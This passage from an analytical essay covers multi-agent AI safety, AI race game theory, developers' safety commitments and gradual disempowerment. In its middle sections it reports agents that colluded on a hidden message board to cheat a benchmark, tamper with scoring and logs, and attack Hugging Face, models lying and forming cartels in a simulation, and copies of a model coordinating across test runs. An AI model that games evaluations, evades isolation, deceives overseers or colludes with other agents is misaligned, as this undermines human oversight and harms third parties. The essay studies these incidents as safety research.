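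The problem disappears if the payoff from both campaigns is u₁ + u₂, because what one agent adds then doesn't depend on the other. Corrigibility is then compositional for any number of agents. But even a small departure from this sum can bring the problem back. If running both campaigns brings a fixed bonus of 0.15, an agent's expected gain from adding its own campaign rises from 0.4 to 0.55, which is over the limit of 0.5.

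The proof assumes one overseer and a payoff that everyone shares. It also assumes that the agents have fixed beliefs, know each other's beliefs, and choose simultaneously without communicating. The main analysis covers two agents. Agrawal and colleagues report finding the failure under many other payoff rules, but the theorem establishes only that such cases exist. It doesn't show how often language models would behave this way, since nobody has shown that they weigh their options as the model's agents do.

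### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved many more agents than any of Anthropic's experiments. OpenAI was testing its agents on the cybersecurity benchmark ExploitGym, in sandboxes that should have kept them apart. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated on OpenAI's premises. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 took part in the attack.

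In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that he and the other investigators found that the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole benchmark within four hours. The agents then spent days working together on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Understanding how the scoring program worked seems to have been the main reason for the attack.

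These agents were not individually safe. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these tests and was using models with weakened refusals on cybersecurity. Anderson also thinks an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. On that view, the failure started in individual agents and the group amplified it.

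The group still seems to have made things worse. Some agents gave their peers' participation as a reason to carry on, and some used methods that others had posted, so the board probably encouraged them to try and helped them succeed. One agent judged the activity malicious and refused to join, according to the LessWrong page of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. But in late August Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

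To tell whether the board caused the attacks or only amplified them, someone would need to run the same agents on the same tasks with and without it, and compare how many attempted an attack and how many succeeded. The agents' transcripts are weaker evidence, partly because 7% of those the investigators examined were spoofed. The origins of the behaviour are also uncertain. METR has called for investigations into which motives drove incidents like this and how they arose from training and deployment, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

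OpenAI suspects that one cause was training models to work as subordinates to other agents, which may have made them too ready to defer to a group. The problem doesn't seem limited to OpenAI. Anderson notes that UK AISI saw copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 use public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. Whether similar training explains both cases is unknown.

### General capability without a general system

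A group of AI systems might also become generally capable before any single system does. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) that researchers have paid too little attention to this possibility. They describe a "patchwork" AGI, in which many agents with complementary skills and tools coordinate to do what none could do alone.

This would be a problem for a frontier safety framework that tests models one at a time, because the group could pass a dangerous threshold while every model stayed below it. Tomašev and colleagues propose having agents trade with one another in controlled markets with reputation systems, audit trails and human oversight.

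The evidence that groups are more capable is mixed. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266, using 27 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process). Agents working independently found 21, using 6.5 million tokens. But about half of the flaws the group found were in code that the independent agents had not been told to search. In the code that both searched, they found about the same number of flaws per token.

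The group found different things, with only 12 flaws in common, and its members learned to specialise. But when Anthropic asked groups of up to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours, the games were consistently bad. The newest model tested, Sonnet 5, was much better at sharing code with other agents, so the weakness may not last. For now, adding agents clearly helps with work that divides easily, but helps much less when every part depends on the others. A single model may also become generally capable before any group learns to work together well.

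### Which agents can a developer fix?

OpenAI was in a good position to prevent the Hugging Face attack, because it had trained the agents, built their sandboxes and switched off the monitoring. Any developer can test its own models in groups, limit their combined actions and properly isolate them from each other. Anderson also recommends monitoring agents with a model from a different family, since copies of the same model may all fail together.

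Training also affects how models treat other agents. Anthropic found that Claude lied to rivals and formed cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated business competition, and attributed this partly to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left the training responsible out of Opus 4.8. The trade-off is awkward because a model that is hard to exploit may be more inclined to exploit others.

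A plan for one developer could therefore cover a good deal of multi-agent safety, but few developers seem to have done much work on it. In August 2026, Anderson found hardly any multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. An audit based on those documents would probably miss multi-agent safety.

Agents with different owners are harder to deal with. If all the sellers in a market use the same company's model, that company could train it not to fix prices, but sellers who profit from high prices might switch to one that will fix them. If the agents also come from different developers, no one company can retrain them all or see all their logs. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that interactions between agents could make it harder to predict how a cyber incident will spread or escalate.

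The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) separates agents "under singular governance" from other agents by covering them in their own chapter. Agrawal and colleagues leave the case of several overseers to future work and expect it to be harder than the case they solved.

In an earlier version of their paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. If both systems wait for human approval, each nation gets a payoff of 6. If both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. Neither nation gains by switching alone when both systems wait or when both act. A government that makes its own system wait will get either 6 or 2, depending on whether the foreign system also waits, and it can't inspect or retrain that system.

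## What can one developer's plan do about its competitors?

Rival AI companies can face a harder version of that government's problem. In the cable example, a government that expects the other to wait does best by waiting too. In a race to build a powerful AI system, a developer may do best by hurrying even if it knows its rival will be careful.

### A race between two developers

Suppose developers A and B each choose to be careful or fast. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A fast developer always beats a careful one, but if a fast developer wins, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0. If they make the same choice, each wins half the time.

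| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0.8 |
| A is fast | A gets 0.8, B gets 0 | A gets 0.4, B gets 0.4 |

If B is careful, A gets 0.8 by going fast and 0.5 by being careful. If B goes fast, A gets 0.4 by going fast and nothing by being careful. So A goes fast whatever it expects of B, and B does the same. Each ends up with 0.4, when both could have had 0.5 by being careful.

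Now suppose A follows an excellent safety plan anyway. B wins, and the chance of disaster is 20%, the same as if both had gone fast, so A's plan has changed who wins without making anyone safer.

This result depends on speed being decisive. If a fast developer beat a careful one only 55% of the time, going fast against a careful rival would be worth 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, less than the 0.5 from being careful. Being careful would also be better against a fast rival (0.45 against 0.4), so both developers would be careful.

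This result also depends on assuming that a disaster is no worse than losing and that the loser gets nothing from a rival's safe success. If a disaster cost each developer 2, going fast against a careful rival would be worth only 0.8 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. If the loser got 0.7 from a rival's safe success, two careful developers would average 0.85 each, which is more than the 0.8 from going fast. With either change, a developer will be careful if it trusts its rival to be careful, but will otherwise still hurry.

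The developers also choose only once, can't see each other's choices and can't make binding promises. Most coordination efforts aim to change one of these conditions.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs. It accepts that people who favour racing see a Prisoner's Dilemma, but argues that they overestimate the prize and overlook how racing makes opponents more likely to race. On that view, racing isn't in a racer's own interest. The paper does share one assumption with the example, that going faster reduces safety somewhat.

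### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

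A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When μ is small, a team can gain a lot by skipping them.

The simplest case is the one where nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, so it gains εse/μ. But with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and it has now made that win riskier, which costs it ε/n. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

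s = μ ÷ (e × n), or 1 if that is smaller

With five teams, full enmity and μ = 2, each team chooses s = 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where teams know their own capability and where they know everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
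|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity always reduces the risk, and adding teams usually increases it. An exception can arise when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak.

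Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of only 0.3. Teams that know no one's capability, including their own, can't tell when the race is close, so they don't cut safety in response. When μ and e are both low, though, the race can be safer if all capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own.

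These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, only the winning team's precautions matter, so a careless team that comes second does no harm. The model also assumes that a disaster hits every team equally, as *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) puts more emphasis on the risk from teams that trail the leader, because the least cautious actor might determine the outcome for everyone. It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 artificial general intelligence research programmes in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programmes were presumably far from the frontier, but a safety plan for the leading company would not cover any of them.

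### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required caution regardless of what competitors did. It committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it replaced the policy with version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

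Anthropic's reason was a collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that the level of risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

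The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.
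- **Competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary.
- **One competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

"Highly capable" means roughly that a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

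The first two clauses would make sense in the two-developer race. If both developers adopted them and could see each other's choices, A would get 0.4 instead of 0.5 by hurrying, because B would hurry too. But the clauses commit Anthropic to nothing when a close rival is reckless, which is when the danger is greatest. Anthropic says it would also strongly consider pausing in other situations, but it doesn't promise to.

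They also require evidence that may be hard to get. If five competitors each had an independent 90% chance of providing strong evidence of their safeguards, there would be only a 59% chance that all five did. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. This is awkward for a company to judge about itself, because it can move faster if it concludes that it has lost its lead.

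Under the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly announce the adjustment.

Critics of the new Anthropic policy object mainly to the loss of a fixed limit. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable. He still preferred that it retreat openly rather than silently just before a release. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people disagreed about how much had changed. One side noted that earlier writing on if-then commitments had already discussed escape clauses and relied on changing public policy. The other replied that "if needed" would be a strange way to say that a company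 would delay only if others did.

The race example supports Anthropic's point that pausing alone may not lower the risk. But in the example A's choice can't influence B's, while real companies copy each other. Other companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, and GovAI says these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Nobody can tell how much the promise to pause contributed to that. Still, the spread of these frameworks is a reason to doubt that one developer's commitments are pointless until everyone else makes them.

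### The attempts to slow down together

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors. He also thought that agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could have caused catastrophic damage. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment.

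Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of unchecked progress, and their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. Amodei conceded that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

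His essay links to a public letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which can show support for an idea but can't enforce it. The replies from other companies had the same limitation. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the direction.

Even this loose agreement led to a lawsuit. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier". Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) covered the suit on 21 September, nine days after the essay appeared.

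On 29 September, the White House announced a voluntary accord in which developers agreed to police themselves. On 3 December, officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will aim for an independent board committee to meet and review its compliance.

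These dates make the accord easier to check than a statement of support. But each company chooses its own auditor and reviews its own compliance through its own board, and none of the milestones limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Although several companies signed the accord, its commitments mostly concern each company's own models.

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported on 26 September that the United States and China would hold their first "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The channel could stop one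 government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it leaves both free to race to develop AI. Trump had also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails.

By 30 November, Amodei was asking for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Under the proposal described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company that built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, except for safety work. The law would exempt smaller companies.

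Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei described this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He argued that self-regulation is not enough, because one company that refuses to comply could endanger the public.

Other industry leaders also wanted government involvement. Ya Libnan reports that Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, and that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, saw "no path forward without regulation". But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were still no new laws or real enforcement.

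Some critics think such a law would go too far. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, because large companies can absorb fixed costs that start-ups can't. Exempting smaller companies partly addresses this objection but leaves some developers outside the rules. Others think the plan does too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

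In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi raises a different objection, to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", where good safety practices help a company recruit and rivals copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that staying ahead speeds up the field. Zvi doesn't think the influence on rivals justifies the speedup, because in his view even Anthropic's best practices fall far short of what superintelligence requires.

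### Research for rivals who don't trust each other

Anthropic's plans for itself include better security, logs of its internal AI development, alignment tests and attempts to break its own safeguards. An auditor who made a list from these plans would probably leave out checking what other developers claim, but the same policy's clauses about competitors can't work without such checks. The auditor could identify some of the missing research by asking what evidence each clause needs.

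The race example roughly shows how much depends on verification. Suppose a regulator fines any developer it catches going fast. If winning is worth 1, the expected fine must be more than 0.4 to make being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches half of all violations, a fine of just over 0.8 is enough. If it catches a tenth, the fine must be more than four times the value of winning, and few companies could pay that.

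Catching violations is a technical problem as well as a legal one. If developers agreed to cap the size of new training runs, an inspector could count their chips and measure their electricity use. But from outside, a data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. A developer might also split a large run between sites or declare only some of its chips. Inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips had done and ways to test those records, such as repeating a short stretch of training to see whether it gives the recorded result.

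Embedded evaluators could do some of this, and Amodei calls them the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable. But they need the developer's cooperation, which is much harder to get from a developer in another country. In the Armstrong model, a team that learns how close its rivals are may also take more risks. A good inspection would therefore confirm that a developer had kept to a limit while revealing as little as possible about how capable its models were.

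Sharing information about incidents involves a similar trade-off. Amodei wants every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. To do that properly, the others need to know how OpenAI trained and isolated its agents, and OpenAI might reasonably regard some of that information as a trade secret. Somebody also has to define a serious incident. The US-China channel will be of little use if one side reports every escape from a test environment and the other reports only attacks that cause damage.

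Antitrust law may discourage developers from cooperating even when it would clearly help. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may keep developers from testing models together, sharing information or pooling resources. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a debate over whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection or whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation.

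It is reasonable to be suspicious when developers agree to delay releases, since customers could lose out just as they do from a cartel. Sharing a test for dangerous behaviour is much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. Researchers could help by working out which safety benefits require an agreement about timing. A law that imposed the same delay on everyone would avoid much of the problem, because companies wouldn't need to agree on one themselves.

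Someone also has to design the delay. Economists have started to study how, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites related work on risk ceilings and development deadlines. Amodei's 60-to-90-day delay would need a test for when a model is "much more capable" and a rule for telling safety work from work that also makes models stronger. Companies might use the delay to collect chips and data, then move even faster when it ended.

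A delay could also let the second-placed developer catch up. In the Armstrong model, with everyone's capability public and e = 1, a leader whose advantage shrank from 0.6 to 0.3 would cut its precautions so far that the chance of disaster rose from 40% to 70%. The delay would have to make AI safer to build by enough to outweigh that increase.

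## Can people lose control without any system failing?

Even if a delay gave every developer time to make its models safe, people could still lose control of their future by using them. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors argue this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and a later version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They think AI could replace people in one role after another until people had little say in how society runs. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi points out that the AI systems in this scenario don't have to be misaligned, disobey anyone, revolt or collude. The process is gradual only compared with a sudden takeover, and Zvi cites an estimate of five to ten years.

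### Why societies serve people

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and governments mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because all three depend on human work and thought.
3. AI can replace more and more of that work and thought.
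4. Competition rewards those who make the switch. A company or government that refuses loses ground to others.
5. Once institutions need people less, they have less reason to serve them, and people have fewer ways to push back.
6. Losing influence in one area makes it harder to keep influence in the others.

If all six steps hold, people could end up unable to control resources or influence decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this an existential risk, because people might then be unable even to feed themselves.

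Employers have to pay workers enough to keep them, and workers' spending gives companies a reason to make what workers want. If AI does the work for less, people have less to bargain with and less to spend.

Culture also depends on people, though less obviously, because beliefs that left their followers dead or destitute have tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce most writing, art and companionship, beliefs can spread without keeping anyone alive or productive, possibly including the belief that people should step aside for AI.

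Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Zvi thinks the paper says too little about this. He notes that even dictators have had to worry about rebellion and keep people able to work and fight. AI could replace the officials and soldiers and give governments new ways to influence what citizens believe.

These changes reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising against laws that protect jobs. If they succeed, they replace more workers and have more to spend.

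### A treasury that no longer needs wages

Imagine a country whose government collects $100 billion a year, mostly by taxing wages. Over ten years, AI-run companies take over most of the work. The government still collects $100 billion, but most of it now comes from those companies.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages | $80 billion | $10 billion |
| Tax on company profits | $20 billion | $90 billion |
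| Wage tax lost if everyone strikes for a month | $6.7 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Tax lost if the largest company leaves | $2 billion | $20 billion |

A month-long general strike used to cost the government more than three times as much as losing its largest company, but now it costs about one twenty-fourth as much. The strike also used to stop most companies from operating, but companies run by AI keep operating through it.

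The finance minister asks an AI adviser whether to keep a training scheme that costs $10,000 per person. In the past, training raised a worker's pay by $4,000 a year for ten years. At a tax rate of 30%, the government got back $12,000. Now training raises pay by only $500 a year, so the government gets back $1,500. The adviser accurately reports a loss of $8,500 per person, and the minister, who has promised to balance the budget, ends the scheme.

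Meanwhile, the largest company tells its own AI system to cut costs, and the system recommends asking for a lower tax on data centres. The minister's adviser warns, again correctly, that refusing could cost $20 billion a year. The minister agrees to the tax cut.

Both AI systems have obeyed their owners and told the truth. Citizens can still elect a government that would bring back the training scheme. But the government no longer has a financial reason to invest in its citizens, and it now has one to please a few companies.

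The example leaves out economic growth. If AI made the country much richer, its government could afford to be more generous even with less reason to be. Zvi also doubts that paying taxes matters much for representation. He puts more weight on people's ability to strike or rebel, which is also weaker in the example.

Kulveit and colleagues illustrate the link between revenue and representation with rentier states, which are funded by resources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens' work. Many of these states are undemocratic, but Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive a change in revenue, although Norway still needs its citizens to work.

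### Why a safety case would not show the harm

A reviewer who examined the minister's adviser would find accurate, lawful answers to reasonable questions from a user with no bad intent. Replacing the adviser with an equally accurate model from another developer would change nothing, because that model would give the same advice.

The treasury example also contains no mass-casualty event like the one in Buhl and colleagues' imaginary safety case. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents, rather than one agent causing a single defining event. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society adopts AI and meets people's needs.

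A developer could add a question about whether customers can take back decisions they hand over to its model. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that delegating decisions is not dangerous in itself, since people do it all the time and can usually change the rules or put someone else in charge. Delegation becomes disempowerment when people permanently lose any realistic way to do this. But whether the treasury could go back to human advisers depends partly on whether it still employs anyone who can write a budget, which the developer can't promise.

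Company plans include little about how people could lose control without any system failing. One of Kulveit's co-authors spent two years asking people at the major AI companies what a good future after AGI would look like, and found that most had hardly thought about it. The closest thing to a plan was Bowman's checklist, which the co-author said contained almost nothing about power, the state or people's role.

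### Would aligned AI systems warn people?

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that people would lose control this way if developers could cheaply align each AI system with its user. People would ask their AI systems where a change was leading, and the systems would tell them. Their AI systems could also invest and negotiate for them as skilfully as anyone else's, so people should keep roughly the share of wealth and influence they started with.

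Duvenaud, another of Kulveit's co-authors, accepts that agents aligned with one person or organisation would naturally start working on the problem. Kulveit and co-authors mainly reply that knowing about a trap doesn't always get people out of it, as in the race between two developers.

One reply to Greenblatt describes two rival teams of people and AI systems. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same but insists that its people stay in charge. If only the more powerful team survives, it will probably be Team A, and by then its people may no longer be in charge.

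Greenblatt answers that an aligned AI could gain power for B in the same way, then let B's people decide how to use it. He says the only extra cost would be keeping them alive, and estimates that feeding everyone would take around 1% of world output. Another participant objects that people would want to live at least as comfortably as they do today, which would cost far more.

Much of this disagreement is about whether staying in charge reduces a group's power once or continually. If the group loses 10% of its power once, it will stay 90% as powerful as an otherwise identical rival. If its power falls by 2% a year relative to that rival, it will be 36% as powerful after 50 years and 13% after 100. Greenblatt expects something closer to the one-off loss. Nobody has measured the loss, and it probably differs between, say, a hospital and an army.

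Kulveit also thinks a government's AI advisers would serve the government as an institution, and that institutions often constrain their leaders more than the leaders control them. A citizen who asked such an adviser how to force a major reform might get a polite refusal. Greenblatt thinks leaders would notice a threat to their own power and act on it, which is plausible but would not necessarily help the citizen.

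Advice also helps only if people want it. One commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and almost all would have warned against them. Better advisers would help more when leaders make mistakes through ignorance than when the truth is inconvenient.

### Would owners and voters keep their influence?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that people could lose their wages without losing economic power, because they would still own companies, computers and land. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to these owners. If they do earn wages, governments could take more than half of those wages in tax and give the money to people. Owners could then shape culture through what they buy.

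Davidson expects this to concentrate power in a small number of people, since most people own little capital. He finds it much harder to see how that small group would lose power too, unless AI was misaligned. He guesses that if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

Kulveit replies that property rights and taxes depend on the state to enforce them. A worker whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends can't. Ownership can also become a formality, as in Britain, where the tax authority collects money in the king's name but the king has little say in how the government spends it.

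Another commenter pointed out that the example of the monarchy has a weakness, because English kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after losing a civil war, and James II lost his throne. This looks more like a conventional takeover than a gradual one.

Kulveit's point about culture is stronger. Davidson treats consumers' wishes as a limit on what AI systems produce, but culture also shapes those wishes. Davidson answers that people would own the AI systems producing the culture. Human ownership would protect consumers only if the owners cared about more than profit, and people already run businesses that make money from clickbait.

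Voting might protect people who own nothing. Greenblatt expects voters and shareholders to reject arrangements that would ruin them, provided the AI systems running organisations are honest with them. Davidson suggests giving everyone an AI to represent their political interests. Neither idea fully answers the concerns that AI could influence what voters want, or that governments might ignore voters once voters can't disrupt anything.

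The economist Tyler Cowen questions whether people were ever in control, and he expects rival AI systems to check each other rather than collude against humanity. Zvi replies that nobody had to be in charge while institutions depended on human cooperation, because an institution that failed people badly enough would break down. He adds that the scenario doesn't require collusion, and that checks between AI systems wouldn't necessarily protect people, just as checks between people don't protect monkeys.

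Whether everyone loses influence or only most people do doesn't matter much for a coverage audit. Davidson himself thinks market competition could concentrate power without anyone setting out to seize it. That would also be a structural risk, and a list based on one developer's models could miss it just as easily. The distinction matters more for choosing remedies, because stopping a deliberate power grab requires different measures from stopping a slow drift.

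### Is the thesis too vague to test?

Davidson complains that the paper discusses incentives too abstractly for readers to judge their strength. He wanted specific cases where competition would push people into doing something bad for humanity, and an estimate of how strong that pressure would be. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, even for military AI alone.

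Davidson wrote his own scenario to see whether the thesis could be made concrete. In it, about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs build AI systems that don't seek power but pursue their own aims when they can get away with it. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that tell the truth about awkward subjects. To compete, people end up relying on AI that diverts more than 99% of what it produces to its own ends.

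Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still unlikely. It depends on AI being somewhat misaligned, so he tried a second version without that assumption, in which companies know how to make truthful AI but find that flattering AI sells better. He thought this version was coherent too, but doubted that truthfulness would hurt sales so much.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a different assumption, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose influence. It attributes this assumption to accounts like those of Kulveit and colleagues and of Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The assumption is worth questioning because a society whose institutions were failing might struggle to keep building chips and data centres.

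Researchers could test the thesis. If it is right, governments that come to depend less on their citizens' work should become less responsive to what citizens want, even when elections and laws stay the same. Companies that keep people in charge of decisions should lose business to otherwise similar companies that don't. If neither happened as AI took over more work, there would be good reason to doubt the thesis.

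### What researchers have measured so far

The largest measurements concern individual users. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of "situational disempowerment". This happens when using an AI assistant leads someone to form a distorted view of reality, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Following a model's advice doesn't count on its own.

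Sharma and colleagues found a severe risk of this in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. It was more common when people asked about personal matters such as relationships, and it increased over time. Users also tended to rate these conversations more favourably than others, which somewhat supports Davidson's concern that flattery sells.

This is only indirect evidence for gradual disempowerment. A person can use an AI assistant well and still lose their job, and researchers could not tell from studying conversations that a government had stopped needing its taxpayers. Sharma and colleagues describe the process in Kulveit's paper as more permanent, structural and pervasive than the one they measured. They expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before competing with AI systems working alone.

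*From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) considers teaching as a remedy. It matches lessons on using AI with the patterns Sharma and colleagues found, and suggests that learning how AI works might make people less likely to treat it as an authority or a friend. It calls this link plausible but speculative.

Models of the wider process are mostly descriptive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling* presents it as a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from viable jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds short-sighted policy as a possible cause. A forecast would require estimates of how often each step leads to the next and what could interrupt it. For example, generous public income support could allow people who lose their jobs to still afford basic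 needs.

### The missing research

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to distinguish AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, find the points beyond which people would struggle to regain that influence, and test ways to prevent its loss. They also call for work on "ecosystem alignment", which means preserving human values in a whole society of people, institutions and AI systems.

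Much of this is partly technical. The examples in the table are illustrations of how the work might divide.

| Research area | Technical work | Institutional work |
|---|---|---|
| Indicators of human influence | Measure how often people overrule an AI system, and whether it makes any difference | Track how closely policy follows public opinion |
| Points of no return | Simulate organisations as AI takes over more roles | Find out which skills a government must keep among its staff |
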